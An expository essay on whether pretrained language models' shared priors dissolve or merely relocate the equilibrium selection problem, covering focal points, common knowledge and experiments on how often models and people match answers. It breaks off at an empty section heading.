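# Whether pretrained language models remove the equilibrium selection problem or only move it

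## Games with several equally good solutions

The equilibrium selection problem is the question of which equilibrium players will reach, or should reach, when a game has more than one. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no participant can get a better result by changing only their own choice. Many ordinary situations have several equally good equilibria. Cars can all keep to the left or all keep to the right. Two friends who lose each other in a city could meet at many places, as long as both go to the same one. The problem hardly exists if they can phone each other, but otherwise each has to choose alone, and being clever and wanting to meet does little to help them choose the same place.

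Economists and philosophers have studied equilibrium selection for decades, mostly with human players in mind. The problem takes a new form now that people and companies use language models as agents, which act for them and encounter other people's agents. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that many of these agents learned from similar bodies of text and share design features, and that some run on the same model. Two such agents may favour the same answer before either has learned anything about the other, and selecting an equilibrium would then take almost no effort. But the difficulty may only have moved to an earlier stage, where the outcome depends on which model each side uses, how each side words the task, or which rule both sides have agreed to follow.

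### Nash equilibrium in a matching game

Suppose two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs (van Damme, 2002, *Strategic Equilibrium*). Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing heads is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Both choosing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin. Heads and tails each match a coin-tosser's choice half the time,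 so no strategy does better than tossing a coin, and each player can expect 1/2.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. But his argument for the concept started from the idea that a rational prediction should be unique and that the players should be able to use it. The matching game has two good equilibria, so a player who knows both still does not know what to do.

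Payoffs alone give players no reason to prefer heads to tails. Swapping the two names leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument from payoffs for heads would support tails equally well. Ballestero and colleagues prove the general version for a game with *n* options in which two players win 1 by matching. The only strategy that ignores both the names of the options and the identities of the players is to choose each option with probability 1/*n*. A player who does this matches any partner with probability 1/*n*, and no strategy guarantees more, because a partner who also randomises evenly will match any choice with probability 1/*n*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) considers two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers win, so players who ignore what the numbers are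 have a one in 100 chance of success.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In other games, players can tell the equilibria apart by their payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) set out to find a single solution for every game, and two of its criteria have become standard. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much a player could lose by aiming for each one while unsure what the partner will do.

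The usual illustration is the stag hunt. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria, and (Stag, Stag) payoff-dominates because it gives each player 4 instead of 2. But if the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so stag is better only if *p* exceeds 2/3. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either should therefore hunt hare. By Harsanyi and Selten's formal test, (Hare, Hare) is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Each player would lose 1 by deviating from (Stag, Stag) and 2 by deviating from (Hare,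 Hare), so the products are 1 and 4.

When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance, on the assumption that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, and he cites Robert Aumann's observation that even talking beforehand cannot create trust where there was none. A hunter who plans to take the hare still does better if the partner goes for the stag (3 instead of 2), so a hunter has reason to promise "stag" whatever the plan. Van Damme also describes a result he proved with Hans Carlsson that favours risk dominance. If players observe the payoffs with even a slight error, each is unsure what the other saw and what the other thinks they saw. The payoffs are then no longer common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), and this uncertainty leads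 both players to the risk-dominant choice.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance reliably predicts what people do. In the laboratory game in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium met both criteria, but only half of the subjects chose its strategy.

The criteria cannot choose between heads and tails in the matching game, because both give the same payoff and a player who deviates alone loses the same amount at each. Harsanyi and Selten also rule out using the names of the options or the players' past behavior to choose, since they require a game's solution to depend only on its mathematical structure. A symmetric game must then have a symmetric solution. Here, that means each player tosses a coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1/2, whereas coordinating on either side would give 1.

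### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which a player and an unknown stranger each pull one of ten levers. Both earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels, so each player can only pull one at random, and the expected payoff is 1/10 = 0.1.

If one of the ten levers instead pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1, a player who aims for the full point has nine indistinguishable levers to choose from. If the partner reasons the same way, they match with probability 1/9 and each expects about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, each earns 0.9 for certain, roughly eight times as much. This outcome is also stable, because a player whose partner pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing by pulling any other.

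Payoff dominance is a poor guide here. Each of the nine equilibria on a full-point lever payoff-dominates the equilibrium on the 0.9 lever, but a player looking for the best equilibrium cannot tell which of the nine to choose. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that players can identify by its payoff. Hu and colleagues explain this with symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Shuffling the nine full-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because it changes what the players earn.

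The players give up a tenth of a point because the levers have no labels. If the levers were numbered, and two players who chose by number would pull the same full-point lever with probability *q*, their expected score would be *q*, which beats the safe lever once *q* exceeds 0.9. That level of agreement is demanding but not absurd, and whether a pair can reach it depends entirely on how the two players interpret the numbers.

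### Focal points and conventions

Hu and colleagues deliberately leave labels out, whereas the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people use them in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He observed that people who cannot communicate coordinate more often than the label-free theory predicts. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* gives two of his examples. Asked to name the same positive integer as a partner, most people name 1, the smallest. Asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no appointment, many choose the clock in Grand Central Terminal at noon. The integer example is a particular problem for the label-free theory because there are infinitely many integers, so players cannot choose among them with equal probability.

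Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out to all players for reasons other than its payoff, so that each expects the others to choose it. Grand Central is no better a meeting place than the Public Library, but a traveller goes there because the other person will probably go there for the same reason. Schelling also applied the idea to social roles, which he thought people keep partly because there is no other role that everybody could settle on without discussion. Some problems have several focal points. Aharon and colleagues note that people who must match on a number between 1 and 100 tend to converge on 1, 50 or 100. If players split evenly among those three, they would match one time in three, far more often than the one in a hundred expected from random choice, but would still fail in most attempts.

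In a 1969 book, the philosopher David Lewis built a general account of convention on Schelling's games. A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, when another regularity would have worked as well. Driving on the right is a convention in France because drivers keep right when others do, and would keep left if others did. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, finds many of the idea's key elements in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Conventions are closely related to focal points, because Lewis also used salience to explain how people first settle on one regularity. In a passage quoted in *The Role of Salience in Tacit Coordination*, he describes a salient option as one that "stands out from the rest by its uniqueness in some conspicuous respect". A solution that worked last time is unique in this way, so a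 lucky first match can become a custom. Strangers can use a focal point the first time they meet, but a convention requires a population in which people already behave in a certain way.

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), an experimental study with human subjects, usefully distinguishes three ways an option can stand out. Primary salience is whatever comes to a person's own mind. A person asked to name a city might name the town where she grew up, and two people who answer this way match only if the same city occurs to both. Secondary salience is what a person believes will come to the other's mind. A woman from Leeds matched with a stranger may say London because she guesses the stranger will think of it. The guessing can go further, to what the stranger expects her to think of, and so on. Schelling salience comes from a rule that singles out one option, such as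 "take the largest city" or "take the first in the alphabet", whether or not anyone would have named that option spontaneously. Few people asked for a positive integer would say 1, but the rule "take the smallest" yields only that answer.

An experimenter can separate some of these kinds of salience by changing the incentive. If people who are only asked to name a city agree as often as people who are paid for agreeing, primary salience explains all of the agreement. If agreement rises with the reward, people are choosing strategically. Ballestero and colleagues report that Mehta and colleagues found this strategic behavior, through secondary and Schelling salience. Two copies of one language model that always name the same city will match perfectly through primary salience alone, without any reasoning about a partner.

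### How a language model comes to have an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes a very large amount of text and, at each point, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that came next more probable. Over many such adjustments, the probabilities come to reflect patterns in what people write. After "heads or", for example, nearly all of the probability falls on "tails". In the second stage, tuning, developers train the network further on a much smaller, deliberately chosen set of material, such as example conversations and comparisons in which people or other models judge one answer better than another. This makes the kinds of answer the developer wants more probable. Two companies can therefore start from much the same text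 and end up with different probabilities.

To answer a prompt, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats with new probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model writes out reasoning first, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could have led to it. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are, and at very low temperature the program nearly always takes the most likely token. Ballestero and colleagues therefore treat a model as a function that turns a prompt into a probability for each option. The input is the entire prompt, so its wording and the order of the options can also affect the probabilities.

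A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers before it learns anything about this partner or this game's history. Its default is the option it chooses most often for a given prompt. In a hypothetical example, a model asked to play heads or tails chooses heads with probability 0.95. Two independent runs then match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, compared with 0.5 for players who ignore the options' names.

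### Self-play and cross-play

An agent that does well with a copy of itself may do badly with other partners, so researchers measure the two cases separately. The self-play score is how well an agent does with itself or the partner it trained with, and the cross-play score is how well it does with an independently produced partner. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with such a partner at the first meeting. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which meet on the road every day in situations that neither manufacturer foresaw.

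Their experiments show how wide the gap between self-play and cross-play can be. In the lever game, they trained agents by self-play from 30 different random starting points. Each agent learned to pull the same full-point lever as its training partner and earned 1.0 in training, but agents from separate runs failed completely when paired. The researchers then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The top score is 25. They trained twelve agents with the same method, varying only the network's design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Each pair had worked out private meanings for its hints. One agent, for instance, would hint at a particular colour to get its partner to discard their first card, but another agent given the same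 hint would play its second card.

Hu and colleagues propose a training method called other-play, which pairs each agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner. The method belongs with the question of agreeing on rules, but one of their comparisons is directly relevant to language models. An existing self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and a respectable 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point. With members of a board-game club, its average fell to 9.15, and 85 per cent of the games ended early because the players had run out of lives. The twenty volunteers were not experts, which accounts for some of the drop, but the same people averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent. The self-play agent's good score with agents trained the same way was a poor predictor of how it would do with partners who learned the game some other way.

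## What a shared prior would have to supply

The Hanabi agents that trained only with copies of themselves had no reason to learn hints that a stranger would understand. Language models start from text that people wrote for one another, so they may bring human habits to a first meeting. If models from different companies bring the same habits, they might coordinate without ever having practised together. The argument runs as follows:

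1. Different language models learn from overlapping human text.
2. That text records human conventions.
3. Given the same problem, the models therefore have the same default.
4. Each side can expect the other to have this default.
5. Two models that have never met therefore reach the same equilibrium.

Ballestero and colleagues come closest to asserting this, and they give three reasons why AI agents may be especially good at making the same choices. First, the agents overlap in training data and design. Second, in earlier studies, models gave similar responses in many domains even when nothing rewarded similarity. Third, models may be better than people at spotting focal points because they can take in a lot of information quickly, and their similarity may give them a natural focal point in more situations. They say only that these features "raise the possibility" of unusually effective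 coordination, which their experiments then test. Their theory also assumes that both players see the same labels and that this is common knowledge, so it does not cover partners who describe the options differently.

Other researchers are more cautious. Aharon and colleagues warn that models and people who can say little to each other may fail to coordinate if different things stand out to them. Two agents may also fail to coordinate if different things stand out to their models, even though each is competent alone. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a study of language models in games without communication, describes a "shared-reasoning assumption" that may not hold when conventions or labels differ between agents. None of these papers defends the strongest claim, that any two models would agree in any game, however each side described it.

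### Dissolved or relocated

A shared prior *dissolves* the equilibrium selection problem if partners who know nothing of each other agree without any further arrangement. It *relocates* the problem if they agree only because both sides made the same arbitrary choice earlier, such as which model to use, how to word the task, or which rule to follow when several options look equally good. A choice is arbitrary if another would have worked as well, provided both sides had made it.

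Ballestero and colleagues prove that two users receive the highest possible payoff in a matching game if they deploy the same algorithm, send it the same message, and the algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. The proof is almost trivial, because the two users are in effect reading one answer twice. This is a clear case of moving the selection problem, since somebody had to choose the algorithm, the message and the settings before the game began, and the result gives no reason to expect two strangers to have chosen the same ones.

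The test is to change the earlier choice for one partner, keep the payoffs fixed, and see whether the pair still agrees. The hypothetical model that picks heads with probability 0.95 matches a copy of itself about 90 per cent of the time. If one partner switches to another company's model that picks heads with probability 0.8, the pair matches with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, so much of the agreement did not depend on using the same model. If the other company's model instead picks tails with probability 0.8, the pair matches only 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing coins, so the original agreement depended on both sides having picked the same product. The same test works for the choice of wording or rules, and a pair can pass one version and fail another.

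All these models do depend on one historical accident, the body of writing that people happened to produce. Human focal points similarly depend on shared knowledge, since Grand Central Terminal is a good meeting place only for people who know New York. Any claim that pretraining removes the equilibrium selection problem is therefore a claim about some population of partners.

In zero-shot coordination, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, independent developers are not allowed to share their agents' strategies, but they can agree in advance on a general learning rule that is not specific to any game. Developers can have reasons to prefer one rule over another, but no reason to prefer left over right. Agreeing on a rule may therefore be easier than agreeing on an answer, though the developers still have to do it.

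### Several conventions in the same text

Human text often records several conventions for the same situation. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) mentions the side of the road as an example of a pure coordination game, one in which the players care only about matching. Human text covers both solutions thoroughly, so a model can learn that drivers keep left in Britain and Japan and right in France and the United States. But two models could not work out from this alone which side to take on a road in an unnamed country.

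If 70 per cent of the relevant text described driving on the right, a model that reproduced this proportion would choose right 70 per cent of the time. Two such models would match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, only slightly better than chance, even though their priors were identical. A shared prior produces reliable agreement only when it puts nearly all of its probability on one option, or when both models always take the most likely answer. Always taking the most likely answer would make them match every time, but both would choose the wrong side in Leeds, where people drive on the left.

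A cue about location solves this, because the text records a convention for each country. On a real road, both drivers can see the signs and the parked cars, and each can tell that the other sees them too. Two software agents may not have this shared evidence, since one company's prompt may mention the country while the other's does not. Dates have the same problem. One agent may write 04/05 to mean 4 May and another may read it as 5 April, and both readings have millions of precedents.

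Aharon and colleagues state the requirement more formally. They give each equilibrium a salience score, which measures how much it stands out to a player, and call the equilibrium with the highest score focal. They note that guaranteeing a unique focal point requires strong assumptions. The players must have the same salience function, or scores related by a common order-preserving transformation, and they must break ties in the same way. Without the tie-breaking assumption, if two players both favour the extremes of the range from 1 to 100, one could pick 1 and the other 100.

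An earlier experiment shows what happens when a convention depends on a cue that only one partner has. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) used a language model to steer a second program towards an equilibrium that people would find natural. They observed that people usually discuss and agree on a convention before they cooperate. Their method lets a person write the convention as an instruction that guides the program's training.

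At each point in a game, Hu and Sadigh described the partner's last move in words and used the language model to judge how well each possible response fitted the instruction. They turned these judgments into probabilities over the moves, which served as the prior. The program then learned by trial and error from the game's score, but chose moves that maximised *Q* + λ log *p*, where *Q* is the estimated value of a move, *p* is its probability under the prior, and λ sets how much the prior counts. When several strategies score equally well, the prior can determine which one the program learns.

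The first test was a small game in which Alice can see which of five balls are worth picking up, but can only tell her blindfolded partner, Bob, a number from 1 to 5. Any code that both players understand will work. Ordinary training produced different codes in different runs, and each worked perfectly with the partner from the same run. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten runs ended with the obvious code, in which Bob picks the ball whose number he hears and quits when Alice repeats herself. A fairly small language model, with 6 billion parameters, was enough because it only had to favour one solution, and the players learned the rest in training.

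The Hanabi experiment tested two strategies that people use. Players can hint at a colour to mean "play this card" and at a rank to mean "save this card", or they can do the reverse. Each strategy had its own instruction, and each trained agent followed the instruction it was given. Ten people then each played one game with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

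| Partner | Average score out of 25 | Games lost by running out of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

These scores support a narrower claim than Hu and Sadigh's statement that the language model's prior "effectively captures the human preferences". The prior could represent either strategy, and it helped people only when they knew which instruction had shaped it. An uninformed person found an agent guided by human language no easier to play with than an ordinary agent. The payoffs were the same throughout, so the equilibrium selection problem had only moved to the instruction, which players used to coordinate when both sides had it. The sample was small, and the standard errors of 2 to 3 points leave the two lower scores indistinguishable, although the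 gain from seeing the instruction is much larger than those errors. The study also did not test what a model would do with no instruction.

### Similar answers, expected similarity and common knowledge

Two models may have the same default without either side knowing it. Similarity is a property of their answers, which an outside observer can measure by asking both models the same question many times. Expected similarity is a belief that each side holds about the other. Common knowledge requires an endless series of such beliefs, each about the one before, and all true.

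It matters whether those beliefs are true, because a mistaken belief about the partner can prevent an agreement that the defaults alone would have produced. *Varieties of interpersonal compatibility of beliefs* (1999) explains that theorists usually separate knowledge from belief by requiring that whatever a person knows is true. For example, two models might both name Paris when asked for a city. If one then learns that its partner serves Japanese customers, it may answer Tokyo to be helpful, while the partner still answers Paris.

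Researchers can test whether a language model's choice depends on how the prompt describes the partner without settling whether the model expects anything in the human sense. Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were playing with either an identical copy or "another person". The description had a sizable effect on what the models wrote about the partner in their reasoning, but on average it had little effect on the outcomes. The models may have considered the partner and found the same answer best in both cases, or the default may have decided the answer regardless of the reasoning. Either way, the experiment gives little support to the idea that models coordinate by working out what a particular partner will do.

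David Lewis and the economist Robert Aumann pioneered the study of common knowledge. Lewis needed the idea to explain convention, because drivers who follow a convention rely on other drivers to rely on them. Aumann formalized the idea mathematically in 1976 and proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. His result concerns probabilities about the state of the world, but a language model's prior consists of probabilities for answers, so two models that learned from the same text do not automatically meet his conditions.

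Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that a long series of true beliefs about beliefs can still be very different from common knowledge. Two players each choose action A or B. On most days A is the right action for both, and on a few days B is. Only the first player learns which kind of day it is. On a B day, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which sends back a confirmation, which her computer confirms in turn. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer sent.

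With illustrative payoffs, both players get 2 if they both choose the right action and 0 if they both choose the wrong one. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 3 and the other gets 1.

On an A day the first player chooses A, which is better for her whatever the other does. If the second player's computer has received nothing, he thinks an A day is much more likely than a lost message, so he chooses A too. If the first player gets no confirmation on a B day, either her message or the confirmation was lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, because the second computer only sends a confirmation if the message arrives. If her message was lost, her partner will choose A, and she would lose 3 by choosing B. If it arrived, she could gain at most 1 by choosing B instead of A. So she chooses A. The same reasoning applies to the second player when his confirmation goes unanswered,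 and to every later step. After twenty confirmations, both players know that it is a B day, and each knows that the other knows, yet both still choose A and get nothing.

The result depends on how the players get their information. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) introduces a mediator who keeps the two players equally informed. The players can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action even if each knows only which game they are playing, provided messages fail rarely enough for the given payoffs. Two users of the same well-known model are in a somewhat similar position, because they get their answers from a common source and neither has to confirm anything to the other.

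Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed a more useful approximation to common knowledge. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to the others doing so, and so on without end. An equivalent definition avoids the endless list by using *p*-evident events, which are events that everyone gives a probability of at least *p* whenever they happen. A fire alarm in a small office is nearly 1-evident. Anything that everyone believes with probability at least *p* whenever the alarm rings is then common *p*-belief while it is ringing. Rubinstein's exchange of messages does not create common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half, because the player still waiting for a reply always thinks it more likely than not that the last message got lost.

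Common *p*-belief is also a good approximation to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet extended Aumann's theorem by showing that if two people's probabilities for an event are common *p*-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, lowered the limit to 1 − *p* and gave an example that reaches it. At *p* = 0.95, the two probabilities are at most 0.05 apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* treats such weaker notions as more plausible models of what people know where strict common knowledge seems impossible. That is surely the case for two programs that were built by different companies and have had no prior contact.

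### How good a prediction has to be

A simple matching game requires much less than common knowledge. If the partner chooses option *i* with probability *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, then choosing option *i* has an expected payoff of *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the best choice is the option that the partner is most likely to choose, however low that probability is. In the game of naming a number from 1 to 100, a number that the partner names one time in ten is the best choice if every other number is less likely.

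How good a prediction needs to be depends on what the player could safely get without it. In the stag hunt, a hunter can catch a hare alone, so going for the stag makes sense only if the partner is more than two thirds likely to join in.

When the partner is also making predictions, a player has to estimate what the partner thinks the player will do. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared this to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces and the winner is the reader whose choice comes closest to the average. Each reader does best by guessing what the others will pick, and the others are guessing too. In a matching game, two players can reason to different depths and still match, as long as they start from the same default. If my partner picks heads by default, I should pick heads, and if she predicts that I will pick heads, she should pick heads too.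 If one player starts from heads and the other from tails, further reasoning gives neither of them a reason to switch.

Signalling is harder, because the message is useful only if the partner interprets it correctly. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives an example from a cooperative card game. Player *a* can tell player *c* about a card of rank 2. If player *b* knows *a*'s strategy, she can infer from this hint that she holds a card of rank 1, and play it. Player *a* also has to know that *b* will make this inference, since the hint to *c* is a good move only if *b* then plays her 1.

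### Reveal or signal in the Cat and Dog game

A game called Cat and Dog makes it possible to calculate how much agreement a signal needs. Hayler and colleagues took it from a 2021 paper on training agents for zero-shot coordination. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely in the usual version, on her side of a wall. She then has four options:

- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5;
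- turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free;
- leave the light off, which is also free;
- bail out, which ends the game with a payoff of 1.

If Alice has not bailed out, Bob can guess the animal or bail out for 0.5. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong guess loses 10. Both players receive the same payoff.

Removing the wall is worth −5 + 10 = 5, because Bob can see the answer. The light can do better, since a code in which "on" means cat and "off" means dog gets the full 10 every time. The opposite code works equally well. The trouble comes when Alice uses one code and Bob the other:

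| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice uses "on" for cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice uses "on" for dog | −10 | 10 |

This is the heads-or-tails game with a heavy penalty for failing to match, plus the safe option of removing the wall, which is worth 5. Let *p* be the probability that Alice and Bob read the light the same way. If Bob guesses, signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average. That is at least 5 only if *p* is at least 0.75, so Alice should signal only then. When neither code is more likely, *p* is 0.5 and signalling is worth 0 on average, so she should remove the wall.

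Bob faces a much lower threshold. By the time he sees the light, the chance to reveal the animal has gone, and his only alternative is to bail out for 0.5. Guessing is worth it if 20*p* − 10 is at least 0.5, so *p* must be at least 0.525. If both players put *p* at 0.6, Bob is right to guess once Alice has signalled, but Alice was wrong to signal, because she gave up a certain 5 for an average of 2.

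Suppose each player independently uses "on" for cat with probability *q* and "on" for dog otherwise. They read the light the same way with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so a shared default towards "on" for cat would need a *q* of about 0.85 for this probability to reach 0.75. If Alice favours "on" for cat at that strength and Bob favours "on" for dog equally strongly, *p* falls to about 0.26 and signalling loses about 5 points on average, which is worse than if neither had a default.

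Alice's calculation also depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to guess. If he bails out one time in ten when he sees a signal, signalling is worth 0.9(20*p* − 10) + 0.1 × 0.5, and her threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.775. She therefore needs a belief about how confident Bob is as well as about which code he uses. Common *p*-belief covers both. Suppose the two players run the same model, the model has one stable way of reading the light, and whenever two players run the same model, each believes this with probability at least 0.75. Then it is common 0.75-belief that they run the same model. If Bob follows the model's code whenever he is that confident, Alice can expect at least 5 from following it too, and Bob can expect more than the 0.5 he would get by bailing out.

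Such a solution would depend on the choice of model, so the selection problem would have moved to that choice. It also needs the model to read the light consistently, which a shared prior does not guarantee. When Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse.

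## How often models match one another and match people

Simple matching tasks provide the best evidence that language models have defaults that help them coordinate with a partner they have not met before. Researchers have given these tasks to models and to people, with and without a reason to match, to show how much agreement comes from habit and how much from trying to match.

### The agreement rate

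The agreement rate is the probability that two players who answer the same question independently give the same answer. It is calculated by multiplying the two players' probabilities for each answer and adding up the products. Suppose two models must each name a positive number. Model A answers 1 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2, while model B answers 1 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.7. Their agreement rate is (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.38.

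- Two runs of A agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two runs of B agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.
- A and B agree with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

Each model matches itself more than half the time, but A and B match each other less often than two players who each toss a coin to choose between 1 and 7. In a game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the match rate is also each player's expected payoff.

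Experimenters have to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of answers. If a model names 1 forty times and 7 ten times in fifty runs, the chance that two different runs match is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49), or about 0.67. Adding the squares of the observed shares, 0.8² + 0.2², gives a slightly higher figure of 0.68 because it also pairs each run with itself.

### Twelve open questions

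In November 2025 Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models to name a professional athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. They left the questions open because listing options would have drawn attention to some answers by their position. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of its earlier answers.

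In the picking arm of the experiment, the prompt asked only for a valid answer. In the coordination arm, it added that another language model was answering the same question and that both would get a reward only if they gave the same answer. A third arm rewarded different answers. The researchers also recruited 301 people in the United States and assigned each to one arm. People received a dollar for taking part and, in the coordination arm, could earn another if they matched a partner on one randomly chosen question. For the models, the reward was only mentioned in the prompt.

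| Players | Agreement when picking | Agreement when coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two copies of one model (average of 16) | 58% | 72% |
| Two different models (average of all pairs) | 37% | 53% |
| Two copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% |
| Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% |
| Two copies of DeepSeek-70B | 37% | 74% |
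| Two copies of DeepSeek-8B | 27% | 39% |

Two copies of a model match far more often than two people, but the comparison is somewhat unfair, because asking one model the same question twice is more like asking one person twice, with their memory wiped in between, than like asking two strangers. Pairs of different models are a better comparison, and they still match 37 per cent of the time when picking and 53 per cent when coordinating, compared with 14 and 31 per cent for people. These pairs included models from competing companies, so the result supports the claim that overlapping training text gives different models similar defaults.

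People varied much more in their answers than the models did. Fifty people gave on average about 32 different answers to a question when picking and 11 when coordinating, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave fewer than two when picking. A model that nearly always gives the same answer has little room to improve, and telling it to coordinate can make it match itself less often. When the prompt rewarded matching, 12 of the 16 models agreed with themselves more often, but three, including Claude 4 Sonnet, did so less often.

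In a follow-up with ten of the models, the lowest temperature raised agreement under every instruction. Ballestero and colleagues also gave 14 models personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of the human subjects. With these personas, the models behaved more like people, but pairs of different models coordinated less well. A company that gives its agent a detailed character may therefore make it match other models less often than the bare model would.

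### The shift to the number 1

The most revealing question asked for a positive number. When the models were just picking a number, they most often chose 7, and only 5.8 per cent of their answers were 1. When the prompt rewarded matching, 78.8 per cent were 1. A fixed favourite number cannot fully explain this, because the most common answer changed with the purpose of the question. However, the models could also have reached 1 by the rule "take the smallest".

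The models' choices of letters changed in a similar way, but they matched less well. The letter E rose from 7.8 per cent of the models' answers to 50.1 per cent, and A rose from 27.3 to 46.3 per cent. Both are sensible choices, since A comes first in the alphabet and E is the most common letter in English text, but the models had no rule for choosing between them. Two answers drawn at random from all the models' answers match only about 47 per cent of the time, even though almost every answer is A or E. People matched more often, with 73 per cent choosing A.

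Such shifts show that the models' answers respond to the task, but not that a model predicts what its particular partner will do. Human writing about coordination contains many examples of people choosing 1, so a model could have learned to answer 1 by default when a prompt describes a matching game, just as it learned to answer 7 by default when a prompt only asks for a number.

Changing the description of the partner had little effect on self-agreement, which fits this explanation. Compared with the main prompt, which mentioned another language model, telling models that they faced an identical copy raised self-agreement by 1.7 percentage points on average, and mentioning "another person" raised it by 0.9. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, self-agreement can miss changes in which answer a model picks. If every run of a model switched from Toyota to Ford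 when told its partner was a person, its self-agreement would stay the same, though its chance of matching an American would improve.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026) tested newer models. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told each of 13 models that its counterpart ran the same model, then had the copies play one-shot games with two to ten actions each. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna came close to 1 in four. Most of the eleven smaller open-weight models gained only part of the possible improvement. The researchers chose payoffs that would avoid accidental ties, so players could often identify the best outcome from the payoffs alone. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence about focal points than answers to open questions, such as naming a city, where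 no answer is better in itself than the others.

### Amsterdam and Nottingham

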